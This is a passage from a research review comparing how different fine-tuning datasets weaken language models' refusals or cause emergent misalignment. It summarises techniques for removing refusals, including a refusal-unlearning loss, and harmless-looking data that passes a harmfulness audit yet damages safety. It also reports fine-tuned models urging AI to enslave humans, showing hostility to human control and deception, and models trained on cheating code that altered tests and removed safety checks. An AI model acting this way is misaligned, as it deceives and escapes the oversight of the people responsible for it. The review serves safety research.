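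A difference of three attacks could easily be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues also used a different method to attack the cyber security model at ten points during training. The success rate started at 62.5%, then moved between 57.5% and 70.0% without a clear trend. When they repeated the main comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B with one of the three methods, the order of the milder datasets changed. General instructions raised the success rate by 1.0 point and cyber security data raised it by 0.5. On Falcon 7B, cyber security data raised it slightly more than general instructions did, by 1.2 points against 0.7. LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful clearly raised it the most on both models.

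There is very little evidence that training on cyber security data weakens refusals of cybercrime requests in particular. Sixteen of the 80 requests were about cybercrime, making 48 attacks per model. Twenty of these succeeded on the original Llama, 24 on the model trained on cyber security data, and 22 on each of the models trained on legal and engineering data. Training on CB-Harmful raised the number to 43.

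The two sets of results show that "cyber security" is too broad a label to predict how much damage a dataset will do. Attack descriptions may be dangerous and defensive advice safe, but the results don't establish this, because the Kent dataset was also 115 times as large, the learning rate was four times as high, and the tests were different.

### Which properties of the data went with the damage?

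Pandey and colleagues also looked for measurable properties that might explain why some datasets did more harm than others. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The attack success rate rose with the length of the answers in the training data (0.71), the toxicity of the prompts (0.71) and the toxicity of the answers (0.70). It fell as the answers' vocabulary became more varied (−0.71) and the prompts' tone more positive (−0.66). It had almost no correlation with the similarity in meaning between prompts and answers (0.04).

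These figures look stronger than they are. For answer length, the researchers report a p-value of 0.0009, which means chance alone would very rarely produce such a strong correlation. That p-value requires 18 data points, so they seem to have counted each of the six datasets three times, once per attack method, even though attacking the same model three times doesn't add datasets. With six data points, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value above 0.1, which most researchers would consider too weak to rely on.

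The properties are also correlated with one another. The two harmful datasets have longer answers and far more toxic wording than the general, legal and engineering ones, so anything typical of harmful data will correlate with damage. The results for vocabulary and length may even reflect the same effect, because variety was measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall as a text gets longer and common words repeat.

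To test whether the correlation was causal, Pandey and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here that step was drift, the amount by which a model's internal states change during training. They estimate that 93% of the effect of toxic prompts passes through drift. They also describe a direct effect of toxic answers, but its p-value is 0.588, which is no evidence for such an effect. The analysis can't make up for the lack of matched controls.

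### Removing refusals on one topic at a time

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) compare two topics more directly in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They made Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B stop refusing requests about cyber security and, in separate runs, requests about "safety". The "safety" label is vague and covers 637 prompts from four public benchmarks, which GPT-3.5 had sorted into topics.

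The team used two methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning on requests that the model had refused, paired with answers from another model that hadn't been trained to refuse them. The other, refusal unlearning, needs no harmful answers. The researchers collected the model's own refusals, then trained it to make those refusals less likely by minimising

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)])

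Here x is a request, y is the original model's refusal, and p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give that refusal. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting that controls the shape of the loss. If β is 1, the loss starts at about 1.39, when p equals p₀, and falls to about 0.19 when the refusal is ten times less likely. Making the refusal even less likely lowers the loss only slightly, which helps keep the training from wrecking the model's other abilities.

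The table shows how often Mistral refused prompts on each topic.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Cyber security | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Medical and legal | Privacy | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 45.8% | 28.0% | 22.8% |
| Cyber security, unlearning | 6.0% | 64.0% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 39.6% | 28.0% | 23.7% |
| Cyber security, fine-tuning | 7.5% | 75.0% | 90.5% | 100% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 22.8% |
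| Safety, unlearning | 10.0% | 36.6% | 39.5% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| Safety, fine-tuning | 17.0% | 25.8% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 30.2% | 17.0% | 8.7% |

Removing cyber security refusals also weakened safety refusals but barely changed refusals on most other topics. The average refusal rate across the five topics that no run targeted fell by 1.7 points with unlearning and 3.2 points with fine-tuning. Removing safety refusals lowered the same average by 22.9 points with unlearning and 19.8 points with fine-tuning. Removing safety refusals also reduced cyber security refusals from 67% to 10%, almost as much as targeting them directly did. Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread "emergent misalignment", but they measured refusals, so it is closer to what others would call refusal loss.

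The comparison on Mistral is reasonably fair because the two topics had similar numbers of training prompts (620 for cyber security and 637 for safety) and every run used LoRA. A different model wrote the harmful answers for each topic, which could have affected the fine-tuning runs, but the unlearning runs used no such answers and showed the same pattern. However, the researchers chose training settings such as the learning rate and number of epochs by search, so these may have differed between runs.

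The Qwen results point the same way but are less useful. LoRA removed Qwen's cyber security refusals, but on safety, unlearning with LoRA only made the model write its refusals as computer code, so the team switched to full fine-tuning for that topic. The average for the five other topics fell by 1.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning on cyber security and by 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on safety, but the change of method may explain some of that gap.

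The difference may also have more to do with the breadth of the prompts than with their subject. The cyber security prompts came from two sets of attack requests in one benchmark, while the safety prompts were a mixture from four. Mushtaq and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on the model's internal states. In an early layer of the original Mistral, the pattern typical of cyber security prompts most resembled that of safety prompts, while the safety pattern overlapped with those of every other topic. Refusals then weakened on roughly the topics where the overlap was greatest. With only two topics tested, this match could easily have arisen by chance.

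These results also seem to conflict with the Kent studies, in which cyber security data made models worse at almost everything, including avoiding slurs and toxic text. The amount of training is a likely reason. Mushtaq and colleagues used a few hundred prompts, a learning rate at most a quarter of the Kent studies' rate, and a rule that stopped training before the model lost much general knowledge. A little training on cyber security data may affect only closely related refusals, while a great deal may affect nearly all of them. The tests also differed, since many of the garak prompts were disguised attacks. No one has varied the amount of training while keeping the tests the same.

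Other examples in the dataset can limit this spread, at least in fine-tuning. When Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals on the other topics and some harmless examples to the safety data, the fine-tuned Mistral refused 99% of cyber security prompts and 96% of bias prompts, while its refusal rate on safety prompts stayed low at 27.7%. With unlearning, the refusal rate on bias prompts recovered only to 56.5%. A category that looks dangerous when tested alone could therefore do much less harm in a mixture.

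## Does the subject of bad advice or bad code matter?

Training on harmful examples or attack descriptions mainly makes a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. Training on bad answers to innocent questions can have a stranger effect called emergent misalignment, which researchers have produced with insecure code and with wrong advice about health, money, cars, law and sport. Some of these datasets lead to far more misaligned answers than others, but most of the differences shrink or reverse when the model or the test changes.

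### Insecure code

Researchers first observed the effect with code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to programming, while the original gave none. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

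Programming as a subject doesn't cause the misalignment, since models trained in much the same way on secure code showed nothing comparable. Models also showed no comparable misalignment when the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so the apparent intent behind an answer seems to matter as well.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Openly harmful examples would therefore rank above insecure code by refusal loss but below it by emergent misalignment.

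Training length also affects the result. The team trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, on secure or insecure code and tested them every ten steps. The two groups soon differed in how securely they coded, but their misalignment began to differ only after about 40 steps. A dataset that looks safe after a short training run could therefore look dangerous after a longer one.

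### Why bad advice scores higher than insecure code

Insecure code has a weak and messy effect on open models. Qwen-Coder-32B, the most misaligned of the open models in the original experiments, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. The ordinary chat version of Qwen 32B did not become misaligned after the same training.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got much stronger results with advice. They used GPT-4o to write three datasets in which innocent requests receive bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. After training on one of these, the ordinary Qwen 32B gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset. Fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent.

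The figures for bad advice and bad code come from different versions of Qwen, so they don't on their own show that bad advice is several times as harmful. The test also makes advice look more harmful relative to code. A reader of the researchers' post objected that a model trained on plain-English advice and then asked for plain-English advice has to generalise much less than a model trained on code. Turner and colleagues replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from telling someone to murder their husband.

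They had also checked whether the models were simply repeating their training subject. After training on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport, and medical training did not make the answers more medical. Financial training did lead to more talk of money, though less than insecure code did. A later analysis they cite found more financial answers in the smaller models. So the harm does spread to other topics, but the objection may still explain part of the gap between advice and code.

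The three advice subjects are easier to compare with one another because their datasets have the same format. The table shows the share of misaligned answers in two experiments. In the first, Turner and colleagues added a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, to a single layer of Qwen-14B. In the second, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts outside their training subjects, with eight answers to each prompt.

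| Experiment | Extreme sports | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B with a rank-1 add-on | 9.5% | 16% | 21.5% |
| 168 prompts, eight answers each | 27.3% | 26.8% | 34.5% |

Bad financial advice degraded safety the most in both experiments. Bad medical advice degraded it much more than bad sports advice in the first experiment and about as much in the second, where the two differed by seven answers out of 1,344.

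Even the lead for financial advice almost disappears on another measure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also measured how much training raised the probability of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned answer to the same question. On ten held-out validation pairs, the average shift was 0.296 for the financial model and 0.290 for each of the others. Ten pairs is a small sample, and all the fixed answers came from the medical model, which may have raised that model's score.

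*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) suggests why different subjects have such similar effects. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. The researchers got models to learn this narrow behavior by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Without the penalty, the models learned to be bad in general, which fitted the training data better and was more stable. Models fine-tuned on different datasets all represented general misalignment with the same direction in their internal states. If this holds for every subject, subjects should differ mainly in how strongly they cause general misalignment.

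The choice of model made at least as much difference as the subject. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in all nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, with all three datasets, but the Gemma models were much less affected. When they trained every weight instead of using LoRA, Qwen-14B reached 36% misaligned answers after one pass through the data, while Gemma-3-12B took three passes to reach 10% with any of the datasets.

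### Eight fields of advice, written the same way

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made the fairest comparison of subjects on a single model. They used one procedure for eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. GPT-4o wrote all the questions and the correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and less conspicuous errors. The researchers also had GPT-4o write secure and insecure answers to the original programming requests. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset with three seeds.

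Wrong advice caused a similar amount of misalignment in all eight fields. Insecure code caused less. The researchers attribute this difference to how the data were made and not to anything inherent in code. They also note that a model trained on code tends to answer other questions with code, which their judge model does not score as misaligned.

Betley and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pre-trained. After they trained it on code, it answered every question with code, so they had to present their questions as part of a web programming task. One answer was code that would make a web page display "join my cult", which is arguably both insecure code and emergent misalignment. Discarding such answers will make code look safer as training data than it is, but researchers who count them may mistake the trained habit for broader misalignment.

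Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since satirical or absurd answers count as incoherent under the judge's rubric. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such answers, so the test may have excluded some of their worst answers.

The type of data had a clearer effect on the kind of harm. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, and models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtle errors recommended illegal actions less often than models trained on obvious errors.

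The results may be similar across fields because GPT-4o wrote all the wrong answers, perhaps in a style that suggests malice whatever the subject. An experiment with reinforcement learning makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini in four areas (insecure code, health, law and cars), using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only scores for its own answers and never saw bad answers from another source. It still became misaligned in many of these areas.

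Not all bad code has this effect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for example by altering the tests that were supposed to check them. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. But on other tests it was more likely than a model trained on honest solutions to answer confidently when it lacked the necessary tools, to remove safety checks while pursuing a goal, and to make up facts about events after its training.

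Mistakes made by people also had little effect of this kind. The team trained GPT-4o on insecure functions from public software projects and on naturally poor answers to maths problems. Some of the models scored as misaligned, but they were also incoherent, and models trained on good human-written answers scored only slightly better. Among models with little incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset. The researchers don't rule out a real effect from human data, especially if it is more clearly malicious. But the large effects of "bad advice" and "bad code" come mostly from datasets in which a language model wrote every answer to be wrong or insecure, unlike a company's records, which contain occasional errors.

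### How many bad answers it takes, and how few good ones undo the damage

Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to misalign a model by mixing correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were incorrect.

This looks like a threefold difference between the subjects, but the judge's difficulty assessing answers in code could account for some of it. If a test misses part of the effect of insecure code, it will take a larger share of insecure code to produce a measurable effect. Some evidence suggests that the two subjects differ less inside the model, since an internal signal linked to misalignment rose with only 5% bad data in both cases. The researchers also warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because earlier work on data poisoning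 changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

The ranking of subjects can depend on how much of the fine-tuning data is bad. In a comparison at 50% bad data, health advice would probably have looked harmful and insecure code harmless, even though both cause misalignment when all the data is bad.

Repairing a misaligned model took far less data than misaligning it. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on correct answers. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1% (a single ambiguous answer) with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. At four examples per step, 35 steps is about 140 examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

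Fine-tuning on good health advice almost completely suppressed the misalignment that bad code had caused. However, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour declined during repair, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. A developer who retested only with the usual questions could therefore overestimate how complete the repair was.

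### Thirteen datasets on eight models

All these comparisons used either one model or a few similar datasets. Domingues and colleagues aimed to make results comparable across models and datasets with EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. Six of its thirteen datasets contain Wang and colleagues' obviously wrong advice on cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. Another contains the original insecure code. The remaining six, from a different project, cover medicine, maths, political opinions, malice, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

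The researchers trained each of eight models once on each dataset, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. Every run used LoRA, one pass through the data, and the same learning rate and seed. They chose the most blatant version of each dataset because they expected it to have the strongest effect, although on GPT-4o the subtle versions had done slightly more damage.

Their test has 3,202 questions, about 400 for each of eight behaviours:

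- abusive content
- hostility to human control
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination
- sycophancy

Each model answered every question ten times, and two judge models from different companies scored the answers. The researchers labelled every question by subject and removed those that matched a model's training data. They then left out any behaviour with fewer than 100 questions remaining.

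They then expressed the change in each behaviour as a share of the headroom, or largest possible rise:

shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

The rate here is the share of coherent answers that show the behaviour. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, it also excludes refusals. The formula can magnify a change. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate was already 70% before training, so an average rise of 12 points became a shift of 0.425.

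The matched controls show that the bad answers caused the damage. Training on good answers to the same questions gave an average shift of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the bad answers. Insecure code was the only dataset without a closely matched control, because its secure counterpart shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. Training Ministral-3-14B on the secure code gave a shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. In that model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on any kind of code.

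The table shows each model's average shift over all thirteen datasets. Ability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, maths and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
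| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The same data had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B and moved Ministral more than halfway to the worst possible score. But Ministral also lost ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the LoRA add-on could not change the part that passes information between words. The small effect on it may therefore be due more to the training method than to the data.

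### Two measures, two orders

Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, which let them compare the usual measure of emergent misalignment with their own. The table gives results for five of the datasets, averaged over the eight models.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | Result on the EMERGE test |
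|---|---|---|
| Wrong financial advice | 18% | average shift below 0.16 |
| Sycophancy | 17% | average shift of 0.33 |
| Hallucination | 8% | average shift of 0.31 |
| Insecure code | 0% | discrimination shifted by 0.18 |
| Wrong maths | 0% | deception shifted by 0.31 |

On the usual questions, wrong financial advice looks slightly worse than sycophancy and more than twice as bad as hallucination. On the broader test, sycophancy and hallucination each did more than twice as much damage as wrong financial advice. Insecure code and wrong maths look harmless on the usual questions, but both made some behaviour noticeably worse.

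The averages on the broader test aren't perfectly comparable either. The sycophancy and hallucination datasets touch on so many subjects that removing matching questions eliminated about half the test and left only five behaviours to average. Those five tend to shift more, by an average of about 0.26 across all the datasets, compared with about 0.21 for the full eight. That difference can explain a small lead over financial advice but probably not a twofold one.

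Across all thirteen datasets, the two measures put 21% of pairs (about 16 of 78) in opposite orders. They match much more closely on the general size of the effect, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models. The usual questions can therefore separate datasets with large effects from those with small effects, but they are much less reliable for datasets with similar scores.

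The usual questions also give little indication of which behaviours have changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The questions were especially poor at detecting deception, which was the behaviour that shifted most in nine of the thirteen datasets.

Loss of knowledge could also distort the ranking of subjects. Training on wrong legal advice lowered scores on the science test by 10.6 points on average, while training on wrong advice about cars lowered them by only 0.2. A model that knows less will get more facts wrong, and the judges may count these errors as hallucination. Domingues and colleagues found only a weak link between lost ability and bad behaviour, so lost knowledge probably explains little of the overall damage, but it could still reverse the order of two subjects with similar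 results.

### What survives a change of model and measure

Models fine-tuned on bad advice give more misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions than models fine-tuned on insecure code. Turner and colleagues found this in Qwen, and OpenAI found it in GPT-4o. The average over eight models in EMERGE shows the same pattern, at least for financial advice. No other ordering of subjects has support from several models, but this one may have more to do with the test than with the subject, since models trained on code often answer in code. The EMERGE result for discrimination shows that insecure code can do damage that these questions don't detect.

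No ranking of the advice subjects has been consistent across experiments. Bad financial advice degraded safety more than bad medical and sports advice in two experiments, but about as much as bad advice in seven other fields on GPT-4o. In EMERGE, it ranked above or below sycophancy depending on the measure.

Maths gives an even clearer reason not to rank data by subject. Fine-tuning on wrong maths answers made GPT-4o about as misaligned as fine-tuning on wrong advice in other fields. In EMERGE, fine-tuning on a different set of wrong maths answers produced no misaligned answers to the usual questions. The subject alone was clearly not enough to predict the result, but the models and judges also differed, so the way the answers were written may not be the only reason for the difference.

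EMERGE can't settle whether subjects rank in the same order from one model to another. Domingues and colleagues did find that models mostly keep the same order of vulnerability from one dataset to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. But the lowest correlation, 0.33, was between maths and medicine, so a model that resists one kind of bad answer may be fairly vulnerable to another. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so a small gap between two subjects could disappear with a different seed.

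## Can data with no harmful content damage safety?

Most people who fine-tune a model use data in which neither the requests nor the answers are harmful, such as code, translations, customer questions or maths problems. Such data can still make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Qi and colleagues found with everyday instructions. In later comparisons of ordinary tasks, only code looked clearly worse for safety than the rest, and only in one study. The learning rate and the starting model can affect safety more than the task does.

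### Code, translation, summarising and classification

Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, compared four tasks that companies commonly fine-tune models for, using 1,000 examples of each: summaries of scientific papers, translations from French into English, financial news labelled by sentiment, and code from GitHub. They trained six models separately on each set, then sent every version 205 harmful requests. About a quarter of these asked for harmful text and a quarter for malicious code. The rest asked the model to translate or classify harmful material.

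The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The figures are averages calculated from the published results, weighting the four kinds of request equally.

| Model | Before training | Summarising | Translation | Classification | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39 | 40 | 48 | 37 | 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 36 | 54 | 48 | 71 |
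| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 73 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36 | 45 | 44 | 46 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini | 24 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 80 |

Code did the most damage to all six models, by a wide margin on the four open ones. The order of the other three tasks varied by model. Translation came second on Llama-3.1 and classification came second on Gemini, while on Phi-3 all three did about equal damage. The paper's abstract names code and translation as the most damaging tasks, but its conclusion names translation and classification. The results clearly support only the claim about code.

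Even code's lead is small on the two commercial models. When Jan and colleagues tested one version of GPT-4o-mini three times, the overall rate ranged from 14.6% to 18.5%, so a three-point gap between code and translation could be due to chance.

The damage also varied by type of request. Almost every version still refused direct requests for harmful text, except Phi-3 trained on code, which answered 34% of them. Most of the increase in harmful answers came from requests to write code, translate or classify, so a developer who tested only direct requests for text would have missed it. GPT-4o-mini already answered 92% of the harmful translation requests before fine-tuning, so that rate could not rise much.

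The judge model was instructed to count a request as answered even if the answer contained errors, repetition or incomplete code. It seems to have applied this rule reliably, since its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators at least 92% of the time. But the rule is a better measure of how often models stopped refusing than of how useful their answers would be to a criminal.

Code was also the hardest task to make safe again. Adding safety examples amounting to 20% of the task data lowered Llama-3.1's average to 3% with summarising, 22% with classification and 38% with translation, but only to 50% with code.

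### One field, three datasets

In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained three models on three sets of technical questions and answers about telecommunications, with 80, 8,000 and 600,000 examples. They tested the models on general harmful requests and on 125 harmful requests they wrote about telecom networks, such as how to destroy a public base station. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

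| Model | Requests | Before training | 80 examples | 8,000 examples | 600,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | General | 5.0 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Telecom | 2.3 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 11.3 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Telecom | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | General | 18.2 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Telecom | 7.0 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 26.0 |

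Every dataset made every model less safe, on general requests as well as telecom ones. The smallest dataset did about as much damage as one a hundred times its size. The largest did the most damage, but size may not be the reason, since the three datasets also differ in content.

The study can't show that telecom data is riskier than other technical data, because it has no comparison dataset from another field. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the damage to the lists, tables and formulas common in telecom documents, and write that such formatting is enough to cause it. This explanation is untested, because they didn't train on the same material without the formatting.

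They also tested two public telecom models that gave unsafe answers to 78% of the general requests. These are a different case because their developers had continued pre-training on telecom text and then taught the models to follow instructions using a dataset with no explicit safety examples. The high rate probably has more to do with missing safety training than with telecommunications. Another round of instruction training with 2,500 safety examples mixed in brought both models' rates down to about 15%.

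### Are well-meaning users at risk?

Two groups of researchers have given opposite answers to this question. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with a right answer, such as maths problems and multiple-choice questions, rather than open-ended instructions, which earlier studies had found to be risky. They trained Llama-2-7B on seven datasets of such tasks and concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

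In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) concluded that such accidents are likely. They trained three models on seven tasks, once with a learning rate of 0.00002 and once with 0.0002. The higher rate substantially increased the loss of safety on all three models and most of the tasks. Mistral-7B lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after training at the higher rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

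| Training task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 31.0 | 15.6 | 90.3 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 15.5 | 21.1 | 84.3 |
| Sentence completion | 21.4 | 20.5 | 75.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 16.5 | 21.1 | 77.1 |
| Medical questions | 14.9 | 17.5 | 74.6 |
| Code | 28.5 | 20.7 | 81.9 |
| Translation | 14.0 | 16.9 | 67.5 |

School maths was the most damaging task for Llama 3 and Mistral but the least damaging for Qwen. Code, which was clearly the most damaging task in *Multitask Mayhem*, was not the most damaging for any of these models. Translation was among the least damaging tasks for all three, although it was the second most damaging for Llama-3.1 in the earlier study. The seven tasks differed by at most six points on Qwen, while the gap between Qwen and Mistral was about sixty points.

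Much of that gap existed before training. On one of the three sets of requests, the original Mistral gave unsafe answers 65.5% of the time, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen. The figures in the table average all three sets, so these starting rates can't be subtracted from them directly. But they suggest that Llama 3 changed rather little when it learned to translate, even at the higher rate. So "likely" seems too strong as a general claim about well-meaning users.

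The two findings conflict less than the two conclusions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of earlier studies because those studies used cautious learning rates and models with stronger safety training. That is plausible, but they didn't test Llama-2-7B, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the model. They do show that a reassuring result at one learning rate may not hold at another.

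### Why the training recipe can outweigh the category

In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights θ according to

new θ = old θ − η × g

where g is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change that the current batch of examples calls for, and η is the learning rate. The data determine g. The person running the training chooses η, along with the number of steps, which is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size.

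Raising the learning rate η from 0.00002 to 0.0002 makes a step ten times as large for the same gradient. The gradient changes as the weights do, so the model won't necessarily end up ten times as far from where it started, but it can still end up much further away. Suppose that two tasks both push a model slightly towards answering everything, one slightly more strongly than the other. Neither may do visible damage with small steps, but both may break the model's refusals with large ones. In that case, the learning rate affects the result more than the choice of task does.

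Users also have a reason to choose the riskier setting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the higher rate generally made the models better at the task they were learning. Someone who tried both rates and kept the more accurate model would often have unknowingly picked the less safe one.

The number of training steps seems to predict the damage less reliably. If Djuhera and colleagues held back a fifth of each telecom dataset for testing, as they describe, training took about 10 weight updates on their smallest set and about 1,000 on their middle one, yet the damage was nearly the same. Perhaps the first few updates do most of the harm, or perhaps the 80 training examples in the smallest set were unusually damaging.

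Differences in training setup also make papers hard to compare. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,600 school maths problems left Llama-3.1-8B's refusals intact. In *DataRx*, about 7,000 problems from the same collection damaged Llama 3 8B's safety more than the other six tasks tested. The studies used different model versions, amounts of data and tests, so neither result refutes the other, and the first doesn't show that maths data is safe in general.

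### The same harmless data on two starting models

The cleanest evidence that the starting model matters comes from an appendix to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3 8B on the same 400 harmless conversations, with the same settings and three seeds for each. They scored the models' answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). After fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.12 for the ordinary chat version and from 0.09 to 0.83 for another version.

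Before fine-tuning, the two versions would have scored about the same on a safety test. The researchers had made the second from a copy of Llama whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. They then made it safe again by training it against probes, small classifiers that detect harmfulness in a model's internal states. They suggest, though they say this is untested, that this second round of safety training changed the weights only slightly, so further training easily overrode it. Three other versions with a similar history also lost most of their safety.

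Few companies would start from such a model, so 0.83 is not a reliable estimate of what normally happens. But the experiment does show that a model's score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how well its safety will last.

Which of the two models loses more safety depends on the data. The unusual version of Llama was far more fragile than the ordinary one under harmless data, but somewhat sturdier when a fifth of the conversations were harmful. In that case it rose to only 0.66, while the ordinary Llama rose to 0.86.

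### Data that pass a harmfulness audit

A company that offers fine-tuning can scan customers' data for harmful content before accepting it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that data can pass such a scan and still damage a model's safety. They made sets of harmless examples in which Llama Guard, their audit classifier, flagged nothing. They trained three models on this data and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

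| Training data | Flagged by the audit | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | 0.6% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Obedient identity | 5.0% | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| The harmless set | 0.0% | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful | 100% | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The audit identified the openly harmful data but ranked the other three sets in the wrong order. The set with no flagged examples did by far the most damage.

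According to the researchers, harmful content is only part of what makes data risky. Openly harmful examples teach a model to answer requests it would have refused. Harmless examples can teach the same thing if the model would have tended to refuse those requests too, and this habit may carry over to dangerous requests. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 34% of the requests in the harmless set that damaged safety, compared with 2% in another harmless set and 98% in the openly harmful one.

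This suggests that an audit could include an easy check of how often the original model refuses the training requests. The check wouldn't be enough alone, because in a separate experiment Wang, Hu and colleagues found harmless data that did little damage even though the model mostly refused the requests at first. It is also unclear how often harmless requests that models mostly refuse occur in naturally collected data. A hospital's or a security firm's questions might qualify, since models sometimes refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous, but the study used data created for the research.

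Surprisingly, obedient-identity examples barely affected Llama-3.1-8B's safety here, although they badly damaged it in Hu and colleagues' experiment. This category is hard to rank because it comes near the bottom in one study and near the top in the other, and the two studies used different training settings and tests.

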